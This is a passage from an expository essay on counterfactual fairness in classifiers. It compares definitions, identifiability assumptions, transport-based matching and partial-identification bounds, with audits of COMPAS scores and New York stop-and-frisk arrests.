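Uncertainty about $U$ therefore doesn't make the standard easier for an ordinary classifier to meet. The surcharge on red cars fails for Ada because she is certain to pay it in one world and has a 5% chance of paying it in the other. It would still fail if that chance were 99%. This chance determines how likely it is that Ada's price depends on her race, but the rule still either passes or fails.

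*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) describes counterfactuals as a matching between two populations, and compares it to a plan for moving one pile of sand to form another. The plan is deterministic if all the sand from each starting point goes to one place, and random if the sand from any starting point is split between places. With exact records, everyone in group 1 with $X = 3$ goes to $X = 1$, while with coarse records, 5% of the drivers of red cars go to "red" and 95% to "not red". An ordinary classifier is counterfactually fair if it gives the same output at both ends of every route that carries any sand.

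### When the two versions disagree

The proof fails if the predictor uses something that the evidence doesn't fix. The lender in the earlier example approves women born in odd-numbered months and men born in even-numbered ones. Suppose the lender knows the month of birth but the auditor doesn't. Let $U$ be 1 for an odd month and 0 for an even one, with equal odds. The output is $U$ for a woman and $1 - U$ for a man.

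Given the auditor's file, each applicant has a 50% chance of approval in either world, so Definition 5 holds. But changing an applicant's sex reverses the decision every time, so the probability in equation 4 is 0 instead of 1. If the auditor adds the month of birth to $X$, the evidence fixes $U$ and the lender fails both versions of the test. An auditor should therefore condition on every input that the classifier uses, even those that seem unrelated to the protected attribute.

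Kusner and colleagues state that the two versions are the same if the output is a deterministic function of $U$ and $X$. This is true of the predictors they build, which use only the background variables and features that $A$ does not influence, but not of every function of $U$ and $X$. For example, the two versions disagree if the lender's decision is a deterministic function of $U$ and the title, Ms or Mr, in the applicant's file.

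### Five criteria, from strictest to weakest

Plečko and Meinshausen use the name strong counterfactual fairness for the requirement that the output be the same for every value of $U$. At the other end, one can compare only the average output if everyone belonged to one group with the average if everyone belonged to another. If the causal model is right, a predictor that meets any criterion in this table also meets all those below it:

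| Criterion | Condition | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Same output for a known $U$ | $\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(u) = \hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(u)$ for every $u$ | Nobody's output changes |
| Same output with probability one | Equation 4 | Outputs change for values of $U$ that have probability zero |
| Same distribution | Definition 5 | Possible people swap outputs, as with the lender when the file omits the month of birth |
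| Same average | $E[\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) \mid x, a] = E[\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) \mid x, a]$ | Some people who fit a record gain and others lose |
| Same group-level effect | $E[\hat{Y} \mid do(A = a)] = E[\hat{Y} \mid do(A = a')]$ | People with one kind of record gain and people with another lose |

When the output is a yes or a no, coded as 1 or 0, its average is the probability of a 1, so equal averages mean equal distributions. Scores can have the same average but different distributions.

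The stricter criteria rely more heavily on the causal model. Plečko and Meinshausen point out that no data can verify an assumption about how one person's values in two worlds are related. Their method alters the training data so that any classifier trained on it satisfies the strong criterion if their counterfactual model is correct. If the model is wrong, the classifier may not satisfy that criterion, but its outputs still have the same distribution whichever group everyone is assigned to.

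### What averages hide

Suppose a classifier gives an applicant a score of 0.5, and her record fits two kinds of people equally well. Had she belonged to the other group, she would have scored 0.2 if she is the first kind and 0.8 if she is the second. Her average counterfactual score is 0.5, so the classifier passes a test that compares averages. But her score would change by 0.3 whichever kind of person she is.

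An auditor who reports the total effect can make this mistake by averaging the two counterfactual scores before subtracting, which gives $|0.5 - 0.5| = 0$. Taking the absolute difference for each possible person and then averaging gives 0.3, which is the right figure because her score would change by that amount.

Averages can also mislead when a threshold turns the score into a decision. Suppose a bank approves applicants who score above 0.5. One applicant scores 0.55, and her counterfactual score has a roughly normal distribution with mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.1. If the auditor compares only the means with the threshold, she appears to be approved either way. But the threshold is half a standard deviation below the counterfactual mean, so the probability that her counterfactual score falls below it and the bank refuses her is about 0.31.

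A related shortcut is to replace the posterior with its mean and then run the deterministic test. In the insurance example, Dan is in group 0 and doesn't drive a red car, so the coarse record shows only that his $U$ is below 2. The average $U$ among such drivers is about $-0.06$. Someone with that value would score $2 - 0.06 = 1.94$ in group 1, just below the threshold for a red car, so under this shortcut Dan wouldn't pay the surcharge. But about 49% of the drivers who fit his record have $U$ above 0 and would pay it in group 1, including Dan, whose $U$ is actually 1.

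To avoid these errors, an auditor can draw many values of $u$ from each person's posterior, run the classifier on the counterfactual record for each draw, and record the proportion of draws that change the class. The expected switch rate is the average of these proportions over everyone in the audit.

An average in an audit can reflect uncertainty about the causal graph rather than about $U$. In their study of the COMPAS data, Valério and colleagues used deterministic counterfactuals so that the choice of graph would be the only source of uncertainty. Their switch rates are averages over many graphs, but within each graph a defendant has a single counterfactual record. They add that the procedure could also handle probabilistic counterfactuals.

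### Randomised predictors

In the examples so far, the auditor is uncertain about the person, but a predictor can also be random. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants by lottery, whatever their group, and draws a new lottery number in the counterfactual world. The chance of approval is 60% in both worlds, so Definition 5 holds. The two decisions agree only if both are approvals or both are refusals, which has probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, so the lottery fails equation 4. If the predictor instead added a continuous random number to a score, the two outputs would almost never be equal.

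Kusner and colleagues preferred Definition 5 partly because they doubted that independent randomness of this kind is unfair. They also thought the stricter version less elegant. Alternatively, we can treat the lottery number as a background variable and use the same number in both worlds. Every decision then stays the same, so the lottery passes equation 4 too.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) defines fairness for a known $U = u$ but allows the predictor to be random. The predictor's output must have the same distribution in both worlds for that person. The paper assumes an invertible model, so each person has one set of counterfactual features and the only remaining randomness is in the predictor. The lottery passes this test. The lender that uses the month of birth fails it, even if the auditor's file omits the month, because once $u$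 is known, the applicant's sex determines the decision.

Counterfactual fairness can also apply to predictors that return a set of answers, such as a range of likely SAT scores for a student. For each possible score, the probability that the set includes it must be the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

### Drawing new noise in the counterfactual world

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) put the randomness into the counterfactual world. They consider a university that scores students from their coursework, which depends on gender, underlying ability $V$, and noise such as stress or a distracting neighbour. They assume a student's record reveals $V$.

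The usual procedure would keep the student's own noise and change only the gender and its effects. Their procedure keeps the ability but draws the noise again:

1. Work out $v$, the student's ability, from the record.
2. Set the gender to the other value, and draw new coursework at random from the distribution for students of that gender and ability.
3. Run the predictor on the new coursework.

As a result, setting a student's gender to its actual value returns a random record from a similar student, which may differ from the original record. The first step of the proof above then fails because the output in the actual world is no longer constant, so Definition 5 and equation 4 can disagree even for an ordinary classifier.

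Generali Lince and colleagues prove that Definition 5 then has a simpler form. In the notation used here, the predictor is fair if, for every ability $v$, every pair of groups and every score $t$,

$$P(f(X, A) \le t \mid V = v, A = a) = P(f(X, A) \le t \mid V = v, A = a')$$

This is demographic parity among people of equal ability, also called conditional demographic parity. The proof requires the noise to have the same distribution in every group at a given ability. Coursework drawn for the counterfactual student then has the same distribution as the coursework of real students in group $a'$ with ability $v$, so comparing the two worlds amounts to comparing two groups of real students.

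This can change the verdict, as an invented example shows. Let the noise be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal odds, and let the predictor output the student's homework mark. Stress helps one group and hurts the other, so the mark is ability $V$ plus the noise in the first group and $V$ minus the noise in the second. A student in the first group with an ability of 5 and noise of $+1$ has a mark of 6. If the noise is redrawn, her mark would be 4 or 6 with equal odds in either group, so the predictor passes. If the noise is kept fixed, her mark would be 4 in the second group. Changing the group would move every student's mark by 2 in this way, so the predictor fails.

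Generali Lince and colleagues favour averaging over new draws of the noise, because they regard the noise as an outside disturbance and see no reason to carry it over to the counterfactual world. Kusner and colleagues also allow models in which the background variables influence the features only probabilistically. But the slow trip on Sepulveda is a reason to doubt that the noise should be redrawn, because whatever held up traffic that evening might have slowed the freeway too. A neighbour who kept a girl from her homework would probably also have done so had she been a boy. If we draw new noise, we learn about students of her ability in general, and less about what would have happened to her.

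### Classifiers that output probabilities

Many classifiers output a probability, such as a 60% chance that an applicant will get a loan. The test is still deterministic if the evidence fixes $U$, because there is then only one counterfactual score to compare with the 60%.

*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)*, by Ceragioli and Primiero, presents a calculus designed for such classifiers, meaning a set of formal rules for deriving one statement from others. Each statement pairs a list of facts about a person with the probability the classifier assigns to an outcome. In one example, a married man with an SAT score of 1100, an income of 65,000, a PhD and five years' experience has a 0.60 probability of getting a loan. The protected attribute is marital status, and in the counterfactual he is divorced.

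They keep every feature that marital status does not influence and drop the rest, instead of inferring background variables. They argue that someone who builds a causal model can include as many background variables as necessary, but someone who checks a finished classifier can't change its list of inputs. In the example, they drop income and experience and keep sex, SAT score and degree. The classifier again gives 0.60, so its treatment of this applicant is counterfactually fair. They use the rules of the calculus to check that the shortened record is a legitimate counterfactual. The rules allow one to delete the new marital status and any fact that marital status does not affect, and the check succeeds if nothing remains. One can then require the two probabilities to be identical or allow a small difference between them.

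Unlike the three steps, this requires no assumption about how much marital status affects income. But it discards what the man's income reveals about him apart from his marital status, and needs a classifier that can handle missing features.

In the insurance example, the car-and-race score, $3X - 6A$, passes the three-step test but can look unfair under the rules of the calculus. Changing Ada's race under those rules requires dropping the information about her car. Suppose the classifier uses the average car in her new group instead, $X = 0$. Her score then falls from 3 to 0, entirely because the information about her car is lost. It would also fall to 0 if her race stayed the same, because the average car in her own group is $X = 2$ and $3(2) - 6 = 0$.

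### The probability of sufficiency

Probabilities also arise when someone asks whether a decision that has already happened was due to the person's group. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell imagine Mary, who sues a company for refusing to hire her after she mentioned at the interview that she is gay. Let $X$ be 1 if the interviewer sees the applicant as straight and 0 if gay, and let $Y$ be 1 if the company hires the applicant. The relevant quantity is

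$$PS = P(Y_{X \leftarrow 1} = 1 \mid X = 0, Y = 0)$$

The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the company would have hired Mary if the interviewer had thought she was straight, given that the interviewer thought she was gay and the company turned her down. The example varies the interviewer's perception because that change is easy to imagine. Mary simply doesn't mention that she is gay.

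The same book applies the formula to Mrs Smith, a cancer patient who had a lump removed without radiation treatment and whose tumour came back. In a randomised trial, tumours recurred in 39% of patients without radiation and 14% of those with it. If radiation never causes a recurrence, it prevents one in 25% of patients, the difference between the two rates. It would therefore have prevented a recurrence in $25/39$, or about 64%, of patients like Mrs Smith, whose tumours recur without it. Without that assumption, the trial shows only that the figure lies between 64% and 100%. Group data can thus give a useful probability about one person even when they can't show what would have happened to her. The same calculation for Mary would require an experiment that varied what interviewers learned about applicants.

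Kusner and colleagues considered turning this quantity into a standard for classifiers. In the notation of Definition 5 it is

$$P_{x,a}(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'} \neq y \mid \hat{Y} = y)$$

A predictor could count as fair if this probability stayed below some limit for every record and every pair of groups. The surcharge on red cars would fail under any reasonable limit, because Ada's probability is 95%.

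They rejected the standard for design because it conditions on the output, which can't be evidence about a person before the designer has decided how to compute it.

That objection doesn't apply to a finished ordinary classifier. Its output adds no evidence, so the probability of sufficiency is the chance that the person's output would change. Requiring this probability to be zero for every record is equivalent to Definition 5, and allowing it to be small gives an approximate version of the definition.

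### Police stops in New York

Kusner and colleagues applied a model with uncertain background variables to real decisions made under stop-and-frisk, the New York Police Department's practice of stopping and searching people on the street. They used records of 38,609 stops of men in 2014. Each record includes the man's race and whether officers frisked him, searched him, used force, found a weapon or arrested him.

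Their model has one background factor, which they call "Criminality". It stands for everything about a man, apart from his race, that influenced the police. The factor and race both affect frisks, searches, the use of force, arrests and whether officers found a weapon. They assume that the factor is independent of race. Each man's record has only a handful of yes-or-no entries, so many values of the factor remain possible for him.

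Officers arrested 12.1% of the 4,492 white men they stopped and 19.8% of the 2,414 Black Hispanic men, the highest rate for any group. The researchers then used the model to estimate how many arrests there would have been if all the men had been of one race:

| Race of the men stopped | Arrests |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 5,659 |
| All white | 3,722 |
| All Black Hispanic | 6,439 |

Kusner and colleagues say they offer the model to illustrate the method and do not claim it has a solid theoretical basis. They also call its assumptions strong.

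The totals give some reason for caution. If the background factor has the same distribution in every racial group, then making all the men white should bring the overall arrest rate close to the actual rate for white men. That rate is 12.1%, which would mean about 4,670 arrests, well above the total of 3,722. For Black Hispanic men, the rate of 19.8% would mean about 7,640 arrests, well above 6,439. The fitted model may not reproduce the recorded arrest rates, or the researchers may have counted only men whose probability of arrest passed some threshold, which can make the total too low when most of the probabilities are small.

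The records also cover only men whom the police stopped. If officers stopped Black Hispanic men on weaker grounds than white men, the background factor would tend to be lower among the Black Hispanic men in the data, even if it were independent of race across the city. The model would then underestimate the effect of race on arrests.

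## Can the background variables be recovered from data?

In the examples so far, the equations were given or, as in the model of police stops, researchers assumed them. Anyone testing a real classifier must first find the equations. Data can rule out many candidates, but more than one usually remains, and those that remain can give different results for the same person.

### One set of data, four answers

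Silva shows this with a single feature. Let $X_0$ be the value that a person has, or would have, in group 0, and let $X_1$ be the same person's value in group 1. Suppose both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and neither is related to the group the person is actually in. The cross-world correlation, $r$, is the correlation between $X_0$ and $X_1$. If $r$ is 1, everyone has the same value in both groups. If $r$ is 0, knowing one value doesn't help predict the other. If $r$ is $-1$, one value is the negative of the other, so whoever is highest in one group would be lowest in the other.

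A classifier accepts everyone with $X$ above 0. It accepts an applicant who is in group 0 and has $X = 1$. By the standard formula for correlated normal variables, her value in group 1 would follow

$$X_1 \mid X_0 = 1 \;\sim\; N(r,\; 1 - r^2)$$

With $r = 0.8$, this distribution has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6. The threshold of 0 is 1.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the classifier would accept her with probability 0.91. The table also gives the expected switch rate for the whole population, which is $\arccos(r)/\pi$.

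| $r$ | Her $X$ in group 1 | Probability of acceptance in group 1 | Expected switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exactly 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.8 | mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.6 | 0.91 | 20% |
| 0 | mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| −1 | exactly −1 | 0 | 100% |

The classifier is counterfactually fair only if $r$ is 1, but all four models fit the same data, with an identical bell curve in each group and an acceptance rate of one half. Even randomly assigning people to groups would not distinguish the models. An experimenter would observe $X_0$ for some people and $X_1$ for others, which again gives two identical bell curves. The value of $r$ affects only how $X_0$ and $X_1$ are paired, and nobody can observe both for the same person.

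The insurance model's equation, $X = 2A + U$, has only one $U$, so it implicitly assumes that each driver has the same background value in both worlds. We could instead write $X = 2A + U_A$, where each driver has a separate background value for each group and the two values have correlation $r$. Silva points out that no experiment can distinguish these two kinds of equation. If $r$ were 0.8, Ada's car in the other group would score 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, instead of exactly 1. The car-and-race score, $3X - 6A$, passes the test under the original equation because Ada would score 3 in either group. Under the new equation it would fail, because her actual score would still be 3 but her score in the other group would average 2.4, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

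In a passage from their first paper that Silva quotes, Kusner and colleagues had already noted that infinitely many structural equations fit the same data, even when the data include experiments on every variable. They advise treating a model that has passed the available checks as a conjecture and revising it when new measurements contradict it.

In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) model the link between the actual and counterfactual worlds explicitly, by having the modeller assign a probability to each pair of outcomes, one from each world. In one of their examples, 90% of patients with a disease survive. Suppose 89% survive in both worlds, 9% die in both, and 1% fall into each of the two mixed cases. A patient who survives in the actual world then has a $0.89/0.90$, or about 99%, chance of surviving in the counterfactual one. If the worlds had nothing in common, the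 chance would be 90%. Park and colleagues object that structural causal models always assume the maximum overlap, because every background variable keeps its value. Their approach allows any degree of overlap, but the modeller still has to choose it without data on both worlds.

### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid criticised assumptions of this sort in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000). In Silva's summary, Dawid argues that they are metaphysical because no possible experiment could falsify some of their most general implications. In Silva's own example, someone who believes that $r$ is 1 and someone who believes that it is 0 will agree about every possible observation, so it is hard to say what fact they disagree about.

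Silva shares Dawid's dislike of counterfactuals where they aren't needed. Many studies of treatments, for instance, need only a comparison of average results. But Silva replies that some questions do need counterfactuals, and that even Dawid accepts they have genuine uses despite the untestable assumptions. When the data don't determine a single answer, Silva recommends reporting a range of answers in addition to the usual margin of error.

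The reply justifies asking the question but doesn't settle the choice of $r$. The court in the Carson case asked about one employee, and an average over employees would not have answered its question. But an auditor who produces exactly one counterfactual record for each person assumes the strongest possible link between the actual and counterfactual worlds, and needs a reason for that assumption.

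### Assumptions that give a single answer

The simplest way to get a single value from abduction is to assume additive errors:

$$X = g(A) + U$$

Here $g$ can be any function. Subtracting $g(A)$ from $X$ gives $U$, and changing a person's group from $a$ to $a'$ shifts $X$ by $g(a') - g(a)$. This shift is the same for everyone, so the assumption rules out group membership affecting some people more than others. For example, parenthood could not reduce publications more for academics with little help at home than for academics with a nanny.

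An additive model can produce counterfactuals with impossible values. De Lara and colleagues applied one to records of law school students, adding a fixed amount to each Black student's college grades and test score to obtain a white counterfactual. Some of the counterfactual students had grade averages above 4.0, the highest possible average.

A weaker assumption is that the feature depends on one background variable, and rises with it in every group:

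$$X = f(A, U), \qquad f(a, u) \text{ increasing in } u \text{ for each } a$$

If $U$ is also independent of $A$, a person keeps the same rank in either group. Someone who is above 90% of group 1 would have been above 90% of group 0. Writing $F_a(x)$ for the share of group $a$ with a feature value of at most $x$, the counterfactual value is

$$x' = F_{a'}^{-1}(F_a(x))$$

Anyone with enough records from both groups can calculate this without knowing $f$ or $U$.

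The two assumptions can lead to different verdicts. Suppose test scores are normal, with mean 50 and standard deviation 10 in group 0, and mean 60 and standard deviation 20 in group 1. A college admits everyone above 80. A candidate from group 1 scores 100, which is two standard deviations above her group's mean. If she keeps her rank, she would have scored 70 in group 0 and the college would have rejected her. If we instead subtract the difference between the means, she would have scored 90 and the college would have admitted her. The data here count against the additive model, because additive errors that are independent of group would give both groups the same spread. Equal spreads would not have confirmed that model, though, because the two groups in Silva's example have equal spreads whatever the value of $r$.

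Rank preservation means that if one student is ahead of another in the same group, she would also be ahead if both were in the other group. This fails when a trait is an advantage in one group and a handicap in the other, as with the invented students, for whom stress raised marks in one group and lowered them in the other. It also fails when people respond differently to the same treatment. Suppose two girls get equal marks, one because she is talented and the other because she works hard, and their school gives boys more individual attention. The talented girl might have gained more from that attention, and their marks would then have differed. A single background variable cannot represent the difference between the two girls.

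We can always write a continuous feature as an increasing function of one variable, the person's rank within their group. Silva warns that this is only a mathematical construction. The rank is calculated from the feature, and the calculation doesn't show that the rank causes the feature or that it would stay the same if the person were in a different group.

### What makes a model identifiable

Additive and rank-preserving models are both invertible, meaning that $A$ and $X$ together determine $U$. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) studied the wider class of bijective models in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*. In a bijective model, once we fix a variable's direct causes, each value of $U$ gives a different value of the variable and vice versa. The class includes models with additive errors, models where the group also changes the spread (as with the test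 scores above), and models that apply an invertible function to the sum of $g(A)$ and $U$.

Invertible models can fit the same data equally well and still imply different counterfactuals. One model of Silva's data sets $X = U$ in group 0 and $X = -U$ in group 1, where $U$ is normal and independent of group. It is invertible and fits perfectly, but it is the case of $r = -1$, in which the classifier reverses every decision. A model with $X = U$ in both groups fits equally well, and under it the classifier reverses no decisions.

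The two models differ because they assign $U$ to people in incompatible ways. According to *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023), data determine the counterfactuals of a bijective model only if all the models that fit recover the same $U$, up to a relabelling that doesn't depend on the values of the direct causes. Recording aggressiveness as a percentile instead of a score is harmless, but reversing its sign in only one group changes the counterfactuals.

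Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues give three sets of sufficient conditions. The simplest requires $U$ to be independent of the variable's direct causes, and the variable either to rise with $U$ for all values of those causes or to fall with $U$ for all of them. These are the conditions for preserving ranks.

The other two allow a hidden factor to influence both the direct causes and the variable. One uses an instrument, a recorded quantity that is unrelated to $U$ and affects the variable only through its direct causes. The instrument must strongly influence those causes and take at least as many values as they do, and the variable must still either always increase or always decrease with $U$. The other uses a recorded factor that explains all of the association between the direct causes and $U$.

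They tried all three on simulated video streaming, where they could compute the true counterfactuals. A player chooses a video quality, and the download speed depends on that quality and the network's hidden capacity. They estimated what the speed would have been at another quality, then compared their squared error with that of a standard simulator that assumes quality has no effect on speed. Their error was 4.1% of the simulator's when the player chose the quality at random, 10.0% with an instrument and 10.4% with a recorded factor.

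We have good reason to believe the key assumption in this case, because a network with more capacity delivers a higher speed at every quality. I know of no similar reason why students or employees should keep their ranks if their race or sex changed. The best result also came from randomising the cause, which is impossible with race.

In data on people, background factors may also depend on attributes such as race. In the New York police records, for example, selective stops may have made the background factor differ between races. If so, matching men across races by rank would pair the wrong men.

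Rank preservation applies to one feature at a time. With several features, a modeller who knows the causal graph can apply it to each feature in causal order, comparing each person with others who have the same values of that feature's direct causes. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues say it is not clear how to extend the condition to several features at once.

### Matching the two groups without equations

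The transport-based counterfactuals of De Lara and colleagues handle several features at once and need neither equations nor a graph. They are matchings between groups, as described earlier. The partners assigned to one group must, as a whole, have the same distribution of features as the other group. The matching must also be the same in reverse, so that if a woman's partner is a certain man, his partner is that woman.

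Many matchings satisfy these requirements. In Silva's example there is one for every value of $r$, including the useless one that pairs people at random. De Lara and colleagues therefore recommend optimal transport, which finds the matching with the smallest average squared distance between partners. In Silva's example this gives $r = 1$, because each person is then paired with someone who has the same feature values, so the distance is zero. With a single continuous feature, optimal transport pairs people who have the same rank within their groups.

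One illustration of the method uses the heights and weights of 260 women and 247 men. The method matches a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg with a counterfactual woman who is 177 cm tall and weighs 59 kg. A different calculation, which preserves each man's rank on height and weight separately, produced combinations that, across all the men, were not representative of women. On the law school data, the method gave students in the middle of the distribution partners close to those from the additive model. It avoided the impossible grades but matched some unusual students poorly.

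De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport gives the same answer as the three steps when these conditions hold:

- No feature influences the protected attribute, and the two have no hidden common cause.
- The model is invertible.
- The features are continuous and have finite variances.
- The function that turns a person's features into their counterfactual features is the gradient of a convex function, which is a generalisation of an increasing function to several variables.

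Linear models with additive errors satisfy the last condition because they move everyone by the same amount. But some simple models don't. In one of their examples, with independent background variables,

$$X_1 = U_1, \qquad X_2 = A X_1^2 + U_2$$

Someone in group 0 with $X_1 = 2$ and $X_2 = 1$ has $U_2 = 1$. In group 1, this person would still have $X_1 = 2$, and $X_2$ would be $4 + 1 = 5$. Optimal transport doesn't use the fact that the group has no effect on $X_1$. It reduces the total distance by moving both features, so some people get partners with a different $X_1$. A score equal to $X_1$ would pass the three-step test, but an auditor who used optimal transport would report that it was unfair.

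Transport therefore replaces an assumption about equations with an assumption that people would change as little as possible. This is a reasonable default when the causal graph is unknown, but using it can mean discarding knowledge that the protected attribute doesn't affect a feature.

### Reporting every answer the data allow

An auditor who doesn't want to choose a link between the worlds can calculate the highest and lowest answers that fit the data. In the coarse record of red cars, for example, half of the drivers in group 1 have red cars, compared with 2.28% in group 0. Each driver would have a red car in both groups, only in group 1, only in group 0, or in neither. Suppose that each of these four kinds of driver makes up the same share of both groups, and let $p$ be the share who would have a red car in both.

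Since only 2.28% of drivers would have a red car in group 0, $p$ is between 0 and 2.28%. Ada is in group 1 and has a red car, so the probability that she would also have one in group 0 is $p/0.5$, which is between 0 and 4.6%. The earlier answer of about 5% is the top of this range, and it assumed that Ada would be equally aggressive in both groups. Without that assumption, we still know that she would have had at least a 95% chance of avoiding the surcharge in group 0. For Dan, who is in group 0 without a red car, the probability of a red car in group 1 is between 49% and 51%.

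These ranges are narrow because red cars are rare in group 0. In Silva's example, the classifier accepts half of each group, and the same calculation gives a range from 0 to 100%.

*PC-Fairness* (2019) turns this method into a general procedure for variables with a limited number of values. It represents each possible causal model as a set of shares, each giving the proportion of people whose variables respond to their causes in a particular way. A computer then finds the largest and smallest counterfactual effects that are possible when the shares add up to 1 and reproduce the observed data. The effect and both conditions are linear in the shares, so this is a linear programme, which standard methods can solve efficiently. The resulting bounds are the tightest possible because the shares cover every causal model that fits the data.

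The number of shares makes this difficult, because a yes-or-no variable with four yes-or-no causes can respond to them in $2^{16}$, or 65,536, different ways. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) reduce the size of the problem by proving that a hidden variable needs only a limited number of values. If it belongs to a group of four yes-or-no variables linked by hidden causes, 17 values are enough to reproduce both the data and the counterfactual quantity. Their program draws thousands of models that fit the data, computes the quantity in each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. On a simulated data set of 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true values.

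They then examined the COMPAS scores themselves, which courts used to assess defendants, and counted any score above 5 out of 10 as high. For women, they estimated how the probability of a high score would change if the defendant had been a man:

| Her record | Change in the probability of a high score |
|---|---|
| Misdemeanour, at most two prior offences | +8 to +47 percentage points |
| Felony, at most two prior offences | −6 to +31 |
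| Misdemeanour, more than two prior offences | −36 to +7 |
| Felony, more than two prior offences | −41 to −2 |

Each range is around 40 points wide, and two of the four include zero. They are also narrower than true bounds because they leave out the most extreme 5% of the sampled models. When two models fit the data equally well, how often each is sampled depends on the program's starting assumptions. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

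### Fairness in several models at once

Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) explain in *When Worlds Collide* why requiring a classifier to be fair under every plausible model is too strict. Each model produces its own counterfactual records and therefore its own constraints, and in the limit only a constant classifier satisfies them all. In Silva's example, a single model can have nearly the same effect. If $r$ is 0.8, an applicant's $X$ in the other group could be any number, so an ordinary classifier would have to give practically every record in that group the same output.

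They relax the standard by allowing small differences and occasional exceptions. A predictor $f$ is approximately fair if, for every record $(x, a)$ and every other group $a'$,

$$P\big(|f(X_{A \leftarrow a}, a) - f(X_{A \leftarrow a'}, a')| \le \varepsilon \;\big|\; X = x, A = a\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The designer chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$ and the permitted probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. Suppose that the score in Silva's example is $X$ itself, $r$ is 0.8 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. For the applicant with $X = 1$, the counterfactual score is between 0.5 and 1.5 with probability 0.57, so the condition holds for her only if $\delta$ is at least 0.43.

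To train a predictor, Russell and colleagues add a penalty for each causal model to the usual measure of error. The penalty is zero if a person's actual and counterfactual predictions differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and otherwise grows with the excess. A weight, $\lambda$, determines how much the penalties count. They considered averaging over the models instead, but an average can hide a large violation in one of them, and a regulator may want a limit on the worst case.

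They tested the method on law school grades with two causal models. One had additive errors, and the other had a hidden factor, knowledge, that influenced college grades, test scores and first-year law grades. For each choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, they used the smallest $\lambda$ for which the condition held for 95% of individuals under both models. Predictions became less accurate as $\varepsilon$ shrank. They also predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data, using two causal models with different arrows. Even with a small $\delta$, both logistic regression and a neural network were much more accurate than a constant prediction, and their accuracy approached that of unconstrained classifiers as $\varepsilon$ grew.

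The method protects people only against errors that the listed models cover. The list has only two models, and 5% of individuals could still have predictions outside the limits.

### Hidden common causes

A model can also be wrong because it leaves out a common cause of the protected attribute and the features. Suppose that, because of some unrecorded factor, drivers in group 1 are more aggressive by an average of $c$. The true equation for the car is still $X = 2A + U$. An insurer who assumes that aggressiveness is independent of race will see an average difference of $2 + c$ between the groups' cars and attribute all of it to race.

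The insurer then estimates aggressiveness as $X - (2 + c)A$ and multiplies the estimate by 3 to get the score. Under the insurer's model, this score is counterfactually fair. But changing a driver from group 1 to group 0 actually lowers $X$ by 2, so the score rises by $3c$. If $c$ is 0.5, Ada scores 1.5 and would have scored 3 in the other group.

A sensitivity analysis repeats this calculation for a range of values of $c$. If the score would be seriously unfair only for an implausibly large $c$, the auditor has some reason to trust the result. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) presents a method of this kind. According to Valério and colleagues, it keeps the causal graph fixed, varies the covariance between the hidden variables, and bounds the resulting unfairness.

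How an audit treats hidden causes can determine its result before anyone computes a counterfactual. Rho and colleagues found that African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to have a high COMPAS score. They used a search algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, along with some restrictions of their own, to obtain a causal graph in which race has no direct or indirect influence on the score. COMPAS is therefore counterfactually fair with respect to race under that graph, and the whole gap comes from hidden factors associated with both race and the score, such as where a defendant lives. Rho and colleagues argue that such a gap should still count as unfair when the outcome is an algorithm's output.

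Valério and colleagues assumed that there were no hidden causes, and their classifiers had switch rates of between 26% and 42% for race. Rho and colleagues audited different classifiers, so the two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other. But under the graph that Rho and colleagues used, changing a defendant's race would not change the prior offences or the charge, so classifiers that use such features but not race would have had switch rates of zero.

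### Auditing with many graphs

There are about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ possible causal graphs for ten variables, so experts are unlikely to agree on one by inspection. Valério and colleagues ask the auditor for restrictions instead, such as that prior offences cannot influence race. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Create many versions of the training data by resampling it, and use a search algorithm to find the graphs that fit each version under the restrictions.
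2. Fit linear equations to every graph.
3. Compute each person's counterfactual record under every graph and run the classifier on it.
4. Report the average switch rate and the range that contains 95% of the results.

They first used invented data on 1,000 people, with a protected attribute and two features. For logistic regression, the table shows the share of people with a negative prediction who would get a positive one if they moved from group 0 to group 1.

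| Restriction on the graphs | Average | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0–60.0% |
| Features cannot influence $A$ | 57.9% | 50.0–66.7% |
| No arrow from $A$ to $X_1$ | 0.4% | 0–6.7% |
| No arrow from $A$ to $X_2$ | 18.4% | 0–59.2% |

Every row used the same data and classifier. Valério and colleagues had assigned $A$ at random, so the restriction in the second row was correct, and it almost tripled the estimate. Forbidding the arrow from $A$ to $X_1$ gave an equally precise result in the opposite direction. A narrow range means that the permitted graphs give similar estimates, but those estimates can all be wrong.

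Without restrictions, the search found 1,061 graphs on the COMPAS data. The switch rates reported earlier come from the 352 graphs it found under restrictions that also barred race, age and sex from influencing one another. When white defendants' race was changed to Black, the switch rates had narrow ranges across these graphs: 41.7% to 42.3% for the random forest, 24.5% to 29.1% for logistic regression, and 28.8% throughout for gradient boosting. The graphs still differed on some of the effects of race, but this had little effect on the classifiers' decisions.

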